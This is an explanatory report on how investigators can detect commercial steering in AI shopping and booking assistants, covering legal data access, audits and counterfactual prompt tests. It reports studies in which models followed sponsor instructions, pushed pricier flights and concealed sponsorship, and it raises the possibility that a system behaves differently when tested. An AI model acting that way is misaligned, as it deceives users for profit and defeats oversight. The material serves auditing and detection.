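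Academics and some non-profit groups can request data under Article 40. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what approved researchers can request, including data behind recommendations, cost-per-click figures, A/B test results and product prices. Companies must also supply the codebooks and change histories needed to understand the data. But the research must concern systemic risks. The national regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the request to the company, and it can extend that period. The company can then seek changes to the request and propose mediation.

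Enforcing such rights can take years. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly over researchers' access to data. It accepted X's plan for improving that access only in July 2026, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that some platforms have also hinted at legal action against researchers.

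### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs partly to learn how often it reproduced their articles. They sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It would first remove names and other details that could identify users. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant and that disclosing them would invade the privacy of people with no part in the case.

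On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She found that users were protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI kept, the company would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted who could read it. She also found that conversations that copied no articles were relevant, because they bore on OpenAI's fair-use defence.

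District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had argued that its own search was less intrusive, but Stein found that the law did not require Judge Wang to choose the least intrusive option. He also rejected a comparison with secretly recorded phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had submitted their messages voluntarily.

The ruling concerned copyright and doesn't bind other courts, but the argument against a filtered sample applies even more strongly to steering. If investigators receive only the conversations that mention a paying airline, they can't calculate how often the assistant recommends it, because they don't see the answers that leave it out. A large sample also contains more conversations about rare subjects. If one conversation in 10,000 is about hotels in Lisbon, a sample of 20 million will contain about 2,000 such conversations, and a sample of 100,000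 will contain about 10.

De-identification can make a sensible recommendation look biased, because it may delete details the recommendation depended on, such as the user's home city, budget or illness. Investigators can ask the company to replace those details with broad categories, such as a region or a price range.

Companies can demand records of the other side's tests in return. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Judge Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit of copied articles. OpenAI also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit. Investigators should therefore save every query they send, including those that produced no evidence of steering.

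### Trade secrets and a test environment

Companies often object that ranking code and commission rates are trade secrets. This usually affects the conditions of access more than the right to it. An American court can issue a protective order that limits secret material to lawyers and approved experts, who might read source code on a computer with no internet connection. Under the European regulation on researchers' access, commercial considerations may justify stricter security but not automatic refusal. In Australia, the judge in the Trivago case heard some of the evidence in closed court. Before accepting such conditions, investigators should agree on which findings they can publish, such as the percentage of rankings that commission changed.

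The most practical way to provide query access may be a test environment, a separate copy of the system that the company runs for investigators to query. It should include the frozen model, prompt, catalogue, tools and ranking code, and let investigators switch each commercial input on and off. The model could give completely different advice without the deployer's prompt and product search.

The two sides then have to agree on how many queries the investigators can run. Investigators can calculate this by multiplying the number of scenarios, versions of each scenario and repetitions. With 250 shopping requests, two versions of each and eight repetitions to average out random variation, a test takes 4,000 queries. Testing two dated models doubles that to 8,000, and another 2,000 for following up surprising results brings the total to 10,000. The agreement should exclude failed queries from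 the count and bar the company from changing the system during the test.

A company could also accidentally or deliberately provide a copy that behaves better than its live system. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Investigators can check for this by running recorded queries through the copy and comparing the results with the logs. A ranking formula should reproduce the logged scores exactly if its inputs are the same. A language model's wording will vary, so investigators should compare how often it recommends each product. They can also send some of the same queries to the live system from ordinary accounts, without telling the company which ones.

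### What each level of access leaves out

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries alone can miss failures and give misleading explanations of a model's behaviour. They distinguished black-box access from white-box access, which lets auditors examine and modify the model's internals. They also described "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Subpoena-level access consists largely of this outside-the-box material and a limited number of black-box queries.

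*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it balances the need for evidence against trade secrets and privacy. It also argues that any further access should depend on the hypothesis being tested. That principle suits steering, because someone testing whether a commission changes a ranking needs the commission field much more than the model's weights.

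*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time available for testing. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, but the distinction also helps when negotiating a test environment. A company can offer unlimited queries and still prevent a useful test by withholding the system prompt or allowing only three days.

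An investigator who can only query an assistant may find that it favours a brand without learning whether money is the reason. Contracts and logs can connect the preference to payments, and in a test environment investigators can remove the commercial input and see whether the preference disappears. A preference that the model learned in training would survive that test, so investigators also need to inspect the training data. They may still be unable to prove which examples produced the preference unless they can retrain the model or study its internals.

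## Black-box auditing: measuring recommendations from outside

A black-box audit requires only the access that ordinary users have, so investigators can begin one before a company has answered any demand for documents. They can later use the same method to check that a copy of the system in a test environment behaves like the live one.

### Carrying out an audit

Suppose investigators suspect that a shopping assistant favours a headphone brand that pays the deployer a commission. They would take these steps:

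1. Choose queries that real users have written, and fix the list before sending any of them.
2. Collect the answers through the website or app that people use.
3. Send each query several times, with a gap between repetitions.
4. Save a copy of each page and record the time, the location, the type of account and the model version, if the site displays it.
5. Code the answers, which means recording under written rules which products each one recommends and how it describes them.
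6. Compare the recommendations with a yardstick, such as the lowest price for the same headphones.

Real queries matter because small changes in wording can change the answer. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 kinds of product. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. An auditor who asks an assistant to "name a headphone brand" may learn little about what it recommends.

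The best source of real queries is the deployer's logs. Without them, investigators have to guess what users ask and who those users are. Many auditors create simulated accounts, known as sock puppets. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists building representative samples among the main difficulties of auditing without a company's cooperation. A test with a hundred simulated accounts might show that steering happens but not how many real users it affects.

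At least two people should code the same sample of answers separately, because their disagreements reveal vague coding rules. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a language model does most of the coding, investigators can compare its codes with people's in the same way.

An outsider can judge recommendations by prices or by the criteria in the user's query. The Markup's journalists used customer ratings when they audited Amazon's search results. The baseline ranking is unavailable to outsiders because producing it requires running the system without its commercial input.

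### The 2026 audit of ChatGPT and Google

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind, carried out in September 2026 by researchers in Maastricht, Utrecht and Zurich. They selected 117 requests for product advice from two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept the users' original spelling. The median request was eight words long. They sent each request three times under each of five conditions: the ChatGPT website, the ChatGPT API, the Gemini website, the Gemini API and Google Search, where they recorded the AI Overview. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 answers. Most of the missing answers were from Google Search, where the researchers recovered an overview from only 134 of 351 searches.

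The researchers used Dutch internet addresses throughout. For the two chatbot websites, they opened a new browser profile each time and did not log in. They sent each API query a fraction of a second after capturing the website's answer, so changes in search results were unlikely to explain any difference between the two answers.

| Measure | ChatGPT website | Gemini website | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
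| Answers that state a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers that call a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in products between repeated answers | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Overlap in source domains between repeated answers | 26.0% | 29.8% | 45.9% |
| Overlap in source domains with the same company's API | 12.0% | 14.8% | Not tested |

The first two rows cover only answers that recommended a product or brand. The overlap is the number of products in both answers divided by the number in either. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two, so ChatGPT's 0.178 means most of the products changed when the researchers repeated a question. Its repeated answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted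 a product twice if two answers gave it slightly different names.

A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence. If an assistant recommends the paying headphone brand once, the deployer can repeat the query and may well get a different brand. Nor does one answer that favours a rival clear the deployer. The investigator needs to know how often the brand appears across many answers.

The website and the API shared few sources, and in 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs compared, they had no source domain in common. Some of this is ordinary variation, since the website's sources also changed between repetitions, but repeated website runs overlapped with each other more than twice as much as they did with the API. Manufacturers' sites were more common in the API's answers, and technology publications were more common on the website. A deployer accused of steering on its website could reasonably object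 to evidence from an API.

The researchers compared sources between the websites and the APIs, but not the recommended products, so the recommendations may be more alike than the sources. They also could not confirm which model the ChatGPT website was using. Investigators with subpoena-level access can ask the company which model it was, then test whether a difference comes from the model or from the search tools around it.

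Citations show only part of what influenced an answer. ChatGPT's API returned an average of 37 pages per search, but the final answer cited only about three. An investigator who reads only the cited pages could miss a sponsored page that affected the recommendation, although the data do not show which of the returned pages the model relied on.

The audit measured how answers vary but did not compare recommendations with payments, so it provides no evidence for or against steering. Its figures on wording could still help in a deception case where the company has made no promise, because an assistant that writes "my pick would be" makes it easier to argue that users expect independent advice.

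### Why repeated answers count for less

The audit collected 351 answers from the ChatGPT website, but these are not 351 independent pieces of evidence. If ChatGPT recommends a brand in its first answer to a question, it is more likely to do so in the next two. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of repetitions of each query, and r is the correlation between answers to the same query. The effective sample size is 351 if r is 0, because the repetitions are independent, and 117, the number of queries, if r is 1, because the repetitions are identical. If r is 0.5, it is 351 / 2, or about 176.

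That value of r is realistic for some measures. When the researchers repeated a question, ChatGPT switched between stating and not stating a first-person preference in 21% of cases. With independent answers and an average rate of 79%, it would have switched in about 50%. The ratio of these two switching rates gives an r of roughly 0.6. Investigators should calculate r separately for each measure, because an assistant can keep the same tone while changing the products.

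Ignoring the correlation makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose half of the 351 answers recommend the paying headphone brand. Treating them as independent gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points at the 95% level, but if they carry only as much information as 176 independent answers, the margin is 7.4 points. A six-point rise after the brand began to pay might look like a real change with the first margin but like chance with the second.

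When investigators can collect only a limited number of answers, adding new queries is usually more useful than repeating old ones, once there are enough repetitions to measure how much the answers vary. With r at 0.5, asking 117 queries ten times each produces 1,170 answers with an effective sample size of 213, while asking 390 queries three times each produces the same number of answers with an effective sample size of 585. The new queries should cover different subjects, because "best running headphones" and "top headphones for running" are nearly the same query.

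Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating their margins of error with a bootstrap over queries. They repeatedly drew a random set of queries from the original list, kept all the answers to each query together, and recalculated the result. The spread of those results gave the margin of error without an estimate of r.

### Looking for individual steered answers

Investigators may also want to identify which answers an assistant wrote to sell something. They could ask a language model to read thousands of answers and flag suspicious ones. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested this approach at CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

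The researchers defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including emotional, political and commercial manipulation. An example of commercial manipulation is a cooking assistant that promotes a brand of appliance without disclosing a sponsor. They set up two small models to manipulate the user whenever a prompt contained a certain topic or context, so that they would know which answers were manipulative. They used ChatGPT to generate 400 prompts for each kind of manipulation, half of which triggered it. They then asked ten other models, and later GPT-5.4, to judge from the prompts and answers whether manipulation was present.

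| Judge | Innocent answers flagged, when told what to look for | Manipulative answers missed, when told | Innocent answers flagged, when not told | Manipulative answers missed, when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent answers that a test flags. The first two columns are closer to the situation of investigators looking for steering, because they know what they are looking for. The percentages are averages over all ten kinds of manipulation, so they are only a rough guide to the commercial kind. The test was also easier than a real investigation, since the manipulation was overt and each conversation had only one turn. Most of the judges are models from 2025. Current models may do better, although GPT-5.4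 missed more than the older GPT-4.1.

Even a better judge would struggle if steering were rare. Suppose an assistant steers 1% of its answers, and a test detects 90% of those with a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 answers, 100 are steered and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

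share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate, and p is the share of answers that are steered. With GPT-4.1's error rates from the first two columns, only about 8% of flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct with a 90% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

An investigator therefore can't present a flagged answer as proof that the assistant steered that user. People can review the flags, but they may be no better than the test at telling paid enthusiasm from ordinary enthusiasm. Flags are more reliable when investigators test where steering is most likely. If they choose only queries where a paying brand competes with a better or cheaper one, and 20% of those answers are steered, about 82% of the same test's flags will be correct.

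Flags can also be useful in aggregate, even when individual flags are unreliable. Investigators could compare how often the test flags answers recommending brands that pay with how often it flags answers recommending similar brands that don't. False positives should affect both groups about equally, so a large gap would be some evidence of steering. The brands have to be comparable because a test might flag any answer that praises a luxury product.

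Estimating the total amount of steering from the flags is riskier. With no steering, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 500 of the 10,000 answers, compared with 585 in the example. If the true rate were 6%, 10,000 unsteered answers would produce 600 flags, so the 585 flags would not be evidence of steering. A company will challenge the false-positive rate, so investigators should measure it on answers from the same assistant that they know were not steered.

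Srivastav and colleagues also tested three publicly available models for manipulation, using five prompts for each kind. Every model produced at least one example, but not on every run. In one example, a user asked a small DeepSeek model whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng cars, and its answer included the phrase "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The phrase is disparaging, but it doesn't show that a rival carmaker paid for it. A judge that reads only the text can't establish whether there was a payment, however accurate it becomes.

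### Detecting advertisements blended into answers

A narrower task is to find advertisements inserted into an otherwise normal answer. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on a public collection of 44,727 answers from AI search services. Language models had inserted advertisements into 13,996 of them.

The researchers then imitated advertisers who try to avoid detection. They varied whether an advertisement was overt or covert, whether it appealed to reason or emotion, and which model wrote it. A covert advertisement might mention a product as one option among several, while an overt one praises it at length. Detectors that marked the exact location of an advertisement remained effective through most of these changes, but simpler detectors that could run on a phone or laptop were much less reliable when the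 style changed.

This is encouraging for investigators who suspect that an assistant inserts sponsored passages, but the detectors were trained on advertisements that researchers had created. The team knew of no public collection of real advertisements from language models. Investigators with a subpoena could obtain real examples from the deployer and test the detector on them.

Some steering does not include a distinct advertisement. A detector that looks for promotional passages would probably miss an assistant that only undersells competing products, as in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Heineking and colleagues describe proposals in which advertisers bid to influence the probability of each successive word, which would slightly bias the whole answer and leave no separate passage to mark.

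### Measuring which ads people see

Ads outside the answer are much easier to measure. Lurie and colleagues ran 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and came from 191 advertisers. Retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of the ads.

The accounts represented neighbourhoods with different incomes. The odds of receiving an ad were 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% lower for an additional $10,000. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to settle the question. They also could not tell why income mattered. OpenAI or the advertisers might have targeted the ads by income, or the simulated users might have had different conversations.

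Estimates of how often ads appear depend heavily on the queries. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an estimate from Lurie's team that ads appear in 10–14% of sessions with requests for product recommendations. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a higher estimate, 25–30% of commercial queries, from a preliminary study of 50,000 prompts in 20 categories by SE Ranking, a search-marketing company. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain much of the gap.

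Whether an auditor sees ads also depends on the type of account and the form of the conversation. During its test, OpenAI showed no ads to accounts it believed belonged to people under 18, and kept ads away from subjects such as health and politics. Qiu and Mei report that, according to Microsoft, its Copilot assistant uses the whole conversation in a session to trigger ads. An auditor who sends one short question from the wrong kind of account may conclude that a service has no ads when many of its users see them.

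These measurements help a steering investigation mainly by identifying advertisers and the dates their ads appeared. Investigators can then check whether the assistant recommends those brands more often in its answers. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026), a report from an ad-blocking company, found that the answer above an ad sometimes recommends a competitor of the advertiser. This is expected if ads and answers are independent, but it would also happen if advertising raised a brand's chance of being recommended from 20% to 30%, because most answers would still recommend other brands.

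A brand's absence from the list of ads doesn't show that it pays nothing, since it may pay sales commissions or may have advertised only to people whom the simulated accounts did not represent.

### Innocent explanations for a brand preference

Suppose a careful audit shows that the assistant recommends the paying headphone brand in 40% of its answers, though rivals are as good and cheaper. The deployer can offer several explanations that do not involve the payment.

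The first explanation is that the model learned the preference in training, with no commercial purpose. Parikh traced how this can happen in three openly documented training processes. After learning from large amounts of text, the models already linked the preferred brands to advice. The preference grew stronger when the models then learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. At this stage, the probability of choosing the preferred brand over the famous one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points across the three processes.

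These pairs contained almost no brands. In 260,000 of them, Parikh's search found only three cases where the better answer named the preferred brand in a request for advice. The same training also changed choices unrelated to brands. One model chose pesto as its sauce 5% of the time before the training and 67% afterwards. Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the language models that judged the answers. In the one process with a single judge, GPT-4o, training moved the model's choices about eight points towards the brands GPT-4o favoured.

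An investigator can test the first explanation by asking other companies' models the same questions. If they recommend the headphone brand just as often, the commission is an unlikely cause. Parikh used this comparison to test whether models favour their own company's products. Anthropic's models recommended Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

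The gap for Claude is large, but it does not show that Anthropic wanted to win customers. A model may favour the assistant it is trained to identify as because that assistant appears so often in its training. The comparison can also miss steering if several companies' models learned from the same steered model, because they would all share its preference and none would stand out.

A model's preference for brands from one country can also look like commercial steering. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. The two American models strongly favoured American brands and cultural products, and the Chinese model was more balanced. If most of a deployer's partners are American, an American model could appear to favour them even if it had no information about the partnerships.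 Investigators should therefore compare the paying brand with unpaid brands from the same country.

Sellers may also have optimised their web pages so that AI models recommend their products. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which specially written pages made AI search engines promote a particular product. To check for this, investigators can run queries with web search on and off, if the service allows it, and read older copies of the pages the assistant cites. If several companies' assistants change their recommendations soon after a seller rewrites its page, the page probably caused the change.

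A model with access to web search may not use it. In a small check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked for recommendations in all 42 categories. It never searched, and its preferences mostly matched those of the other models. Search-optimised pages therefore could not have influenced those answers through live search, though they may have been in the training data.

Commercial steering can also come from a third-party tool that returns ads or commission links. Few public tools do this, but one popular shopping tool could affect many users. The links often don't show who gets paid. Pouryousef and colleagues found that 64.9% of ad links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the tool operator's website. An outsider may need the operator's contracts to learn whether the assistant's deployer gets a share.

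A system may also favor a commercial partner's content for reasons unrelated to the deal. OpenAI and Google both have deals for access to Reddit's content. In the September audit, Reddit appeared in 35.0% of the AI Overviews that displayed sources, but it was not among ChatGPT's most frequent sources. Reddit has a lot of product advice, so Google might cite it often even without a deal. Investigators cannot tell from citation counts alone whether the deal contributed.

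### What a black-box audit can prove

The strongest conclusion an audit can support on its own is that the recommendations harm users (proposition 2). If an assistant repeatedly recommends one offer for a pair of headphones when the same shop sells the identical pair for less, investigators can prove the loss from saved pages without knowing why the assistant recommended that offer. When the products differ, investigators need queries with criteria that one product clearly meets better.

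To test proposition 1, that recommendations shift with the deployer's commercial interest, investigators also need to know who pays the deployer and when. They can then run the same audit before and after a payment begins. Suppose the headphone brand's share of recommendations rises from 20% to 35%, while its share on other companies' assistants rises from 20% to 24%. General changes in the brand's popularity cannot easily explain the extra 11-point increase. This is good circumstantial evidence but not proof, because the deployer may have updated its model in the same month. If payments began before the audit, investigators may have no earlier answers for comparison.

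A system may also behave differently when it is tested, so a clean result does not prove that ordinary users receive impartial advice.

Investigators cannot establish Propositions 3 and 4 from the answers alone. The answers do not show whether the deployer's design, a supplier's model or a seller's web page caused the preference, or what the deployer's staff knew. Investigators can narrow down the cause with paired queries that differ only in the commercial interest.

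## Counterfactual querying: changing only the commercial interest

Suppose investigators ask a copy of a booking assistant for a flight from New York to Mumbai twice, once with a line in the system prompt naming Emirates as a sponsor and once without it. The flights, the fares and the traveller's words stay the same. One such pair of queries proves little, because the assistant's answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't change. But if it recommends Emirates in 35% of answers with the line and 30% without it, over enough pairs to make chance an unlikely explanation, the line caused the difference.

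The estimate is the average difference within the pairs:

effect = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ₁ − Yᵢ₀)

Here n is the number of pairs. Yᵢ₁ is 1 if the assistant recommends the paying airline for query i with the commercial input, and 0 otherwise. Yᵢ₀ is defined the same way, but without the commercial input.

In a plain audit, investigators never see Yᵢ₀, so they have to substitute something for it, such as a measure of quality. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, compared how AI companies' models ranked AI products with how those products performed on benchmarks. The models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. That gap might be self-promotion, or it might reflect some quality that the benchmarks leave out. In a matched pair, the product is the same both times, so its quality cannot explain a difference.

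Pairing also prevents errors that come from comparing groups with different makeups. When Pouryousef and colleagues tested tools that return ads to AI assistants, 16.4% of responses to commercial queries contained an explicit disclosure, against 7.6% of responses to general queries. This gap arose because different tools returned ads for each kind of query. Within each of the 100 tools that answered both kinds, the kind of query made no difference, so comparing only the overall rates would wrongly suggest that shopping language prompts more disclosure.

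### The flight-booking experiment

The flight experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that this approach works when researchers control the commercial input. In each trial, they drew three sponsors at random from a list of 23 airlines. They offered the model two flights to Mumbai with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500–699. The system prompt used one of three wordings to mention the sponsors, such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

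Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Each airline was a sponsor in some trials and not in others, so a tendency to recommend famous airlines could not produce these rates.

The random draw also gave the researchers a benchmark for how the models described the flights. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the unsponsored flight. A neutral assistant that mentioned the sponsored flight would describe it more favourably than the requested one at most half of the time, but Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of cases. The models did not misstate any facts about the flights, but they concealed the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight. Investigators should therefore record an answer's framing and omissions as well as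 the option it recommends.

In the main experiment, the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one and all three prompts named sponsors, so the results do not show how often a model would choose the expensive flight without a sponsor. Maier and colleagues partly answered this by repeating the experiment on 12 models. When they added a sentence telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines, the average rate of sponsored picks in ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 3.7%, so most of those picks depended on the sponsor instruction. A cleaner design includes an unsponsored condition from the start. *CAVEAT* (2026), a set of shopping tests for AI agents that operate a computer, keeps the catalogue, prices and best product identical with and without steering.

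Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. The customers were not matched pairs, so the purpose of the trip could account for part of the gap. The wealthier ones were surgeons or executives who mostly wanted to travel for things like a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones had jobs such as warehouse work and were usually responding to an emergency.

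A further experiment isolated money by stating the customer's wealth and the site's commission rate. The researchers then fitted a regression to measure how much weight each model gave to the customer and to the company:

log-odds of the sponsored flight = α + β × (cᵤ − cₛ) / w + γ × r × cₛ

The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The fares of the unsponsored and sponsored flights are cᵤ and cₛ, the customer's wealth is w, and the commission rate is r. With fares of $600 and $1,200, the customer's term, (cᵤ − cₛ)/w, is −0.12 for someone with $5,000 and −0.003 for someone with $200,000. A model with a large positive β avoids recommending the expensive flight mainly when the customer is poor. At a 10% commission the company earns $120 on the sponsored flight, and a positive γ means that the model recommends that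 flight more as the commission grows. The intercept α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight apart from the customer's term and the commission.

Most models responded to the customer's finances, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored picks by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by only a few points, in no consistent direction. They also report that their intercept closely matches the original, but that comparison is doubtful because they read the original intercepts as log-odds, when those intercepts all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities.

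Investigators should remove the whole commercial input, not just lower the commission rate, because recommendations respond only weakly to the rate. A language model may favour a sponsor because its instructions name one, however little the sponsor pays. Investigators who only cut the rate from 20% to 1% could see no change and wrongly clear the deployer.

A post on the travel blog View from the Wing, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the study shows only that models follow instructions, and argues that wealthier travellers might willingly pay more for a better airline. The second argument is weaker when the customer cannot afford the ticket, and the models still recommended the expensive flight in 21.4% of trials where customers had only enough money for the cheaper one. The first objection is sound. Wu and colleagues planted the sponsorships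 themselves, so their results show that many models are susceptible to such an instruction, but not that any airline site or maker of these models gives one.

### What an outsider can change

An outsider who suspects a deployed assistant of steering cannot edit its system prompt or its commissions. They can only change things that should be related to the commercial interest, and each of those changes could alter the recommendations for some other reason.

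An investigator can swap brand names. They paste descriptions of two pairs of headphones into a query and ask which to buy, then exchange the names and ask again. They should also run both versions with the descriptions in reverse order, making four in all, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents strongly favour whatever comes first. If the assistant's recommendation follows the paying brand's name from one description to the other, it depends on the name rather than the description. Reputation could still explain this result, because a model may have learned to rely on it as buyers do. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, chose skincare to study brand competition in AI recommendations because buyers cannot easily judge such products beforehand and rely on the brand's reputation.

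If the deployer rents its model from another company, the investigator can test the same four versions on that model directly, without the deployer's instructions. Suppose swapping the names shifts the assistant's choices by 20 points and the underlying model's by 18. Most of the preference then comes from the underlying model, and the other two points could easily reflect ordinary differences between the API and the website. Because the investigator pastes in the product descriptions, this test bypasses the deployer's catalogue and would miss a deployer that filters out cheap products.

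Investigators can also change the user's profile. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tests personal AI agents with 32 invented users, one for every combination of five yes-or-no facts about matters such as finances, employment and health. Each fact is true of 16 users and false of the other 16, and the other four facts are balanced between the two groups, so a difference between the groups' average recommendations is due to that fact. This method can show which users receive the most profitable recommendations. But it cannot establish by itself that money is the reason, because a person's circumstances also change what suits them and the commission is the same for every user.

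Comparing an ad-supported tier with a paid one comes closer to changing the commercial interest, but the tiers may also use different models or search the web to different extents. Investigators can reduce this problem by comparing brands that advertise with similar brands that do not. If advertisers gain eight points on the free tier relative to the paid tier and the other brands gain seven, advertising probably explains little of the gain. Finding no advertiser-specific difference between the tiers would not rule out steering, because a preference learned in training could affect both tiers equally.

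Asking the assistant for a full comparison table can reveal an option it would otherwise have undersold. When Maier and colleagues asked for a neutral table of every flight before the recommendation, sponsored picks in the ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. However, their request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which would change many recommendations even without a sponsor, so an investigator should ask for the table without naming a criterion for the choice. The table is most useful as a check on the assistant's ordinary answer. If the assistant recommends a hotel that is worse in its own table than another hotel on everything the user asked for, the deployer has to explain the recommendation.

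### Before and after a contract

A contract provides a natural experiment, because the commercial interest begins on a known date. The simplest estimate subtracts the change among unpaid sellers from the change for the paid one:

effect = (paid after − paid before) − (unpaid after − unpaid before)

Suppose an airline's share of recommendations rises from 22% to 31% after it begins paying commission, while the average share of similar unpaid airlines rises from 22% to 24%. The estimated effect of the commission is seven percentage points. This assumes that the airline's share would also have risen by two points without the commission, so investigators should check that the paid and unpaid airlines followed similar trends in the preceding months.

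The main confounder is the reason a company signed its contract when it did. An airline may start paying in the month it opens a new route, and the route could attract recommendations by itself. The contract can also increase recommendations without any deliberate steering. If partners supply live fares and fuller descriptions, an assistant may recommend them more because it has more information about them.

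One contract is therefore weak evidence, but several contracts with different start dates are much better, because a single model update might coincide with one start date but not with twelve. Investigators can also repeat the calculation with hundreds of sets of random dates. If the real dates produce a larger effect than almost all of the random ones, coincidence is unlikely. The end of a contract provides a useful second test. If the model recommended an airline more often because it had added a new route, the increase should not disappear when the airline stops paying.

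Investigators should find out both the date of each contract and when engineers put the arrangement into effect, which may be weeks after the signing. They can get the earlier answers from old logs, but travellers ask different questions in July and in January, which makes answers from different periods hard to compare. If the company has kept both versions of the system, investigators can avoid this problem by running the same queries through both.

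### What only a replay can change

A replay runs recorded user queries through the system again with the commercial input changed or removed. It requires the deployer's cooperation or a legal order, and it is the closest an investigator can come to observing the baseline ranking.

Investigators test a ranking formula by setting the commission term to zero or, if the formula multiplies by commission, by giving every option the same rate. If the formula has no random element, a single change in the order shows that commission affected the ranking for that query.

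The system's own history confounds this test. Suppose a hotel's commission kept it at the top of the page for a year, and it collected more clicks as a result. A model that learned from those clicks may now give the hotel a high fit score, and that score would remain after the investigators remove the commission. The replay would then understate the steering.

In a language-model assistant, investigators delete the sponsor line from the system prompt. But any edit to a prompt can change the answers in unexpected ways. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Investigators should therefore test a third version of the prompt, in which a neutral line of similar length names the same airlines without mentioning sponsorship. If the model recommends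 those airlines as often as it did with the sponsor line, it is responding to their names. That could still be commercial steering if the deployer listed those airlines because they paid.

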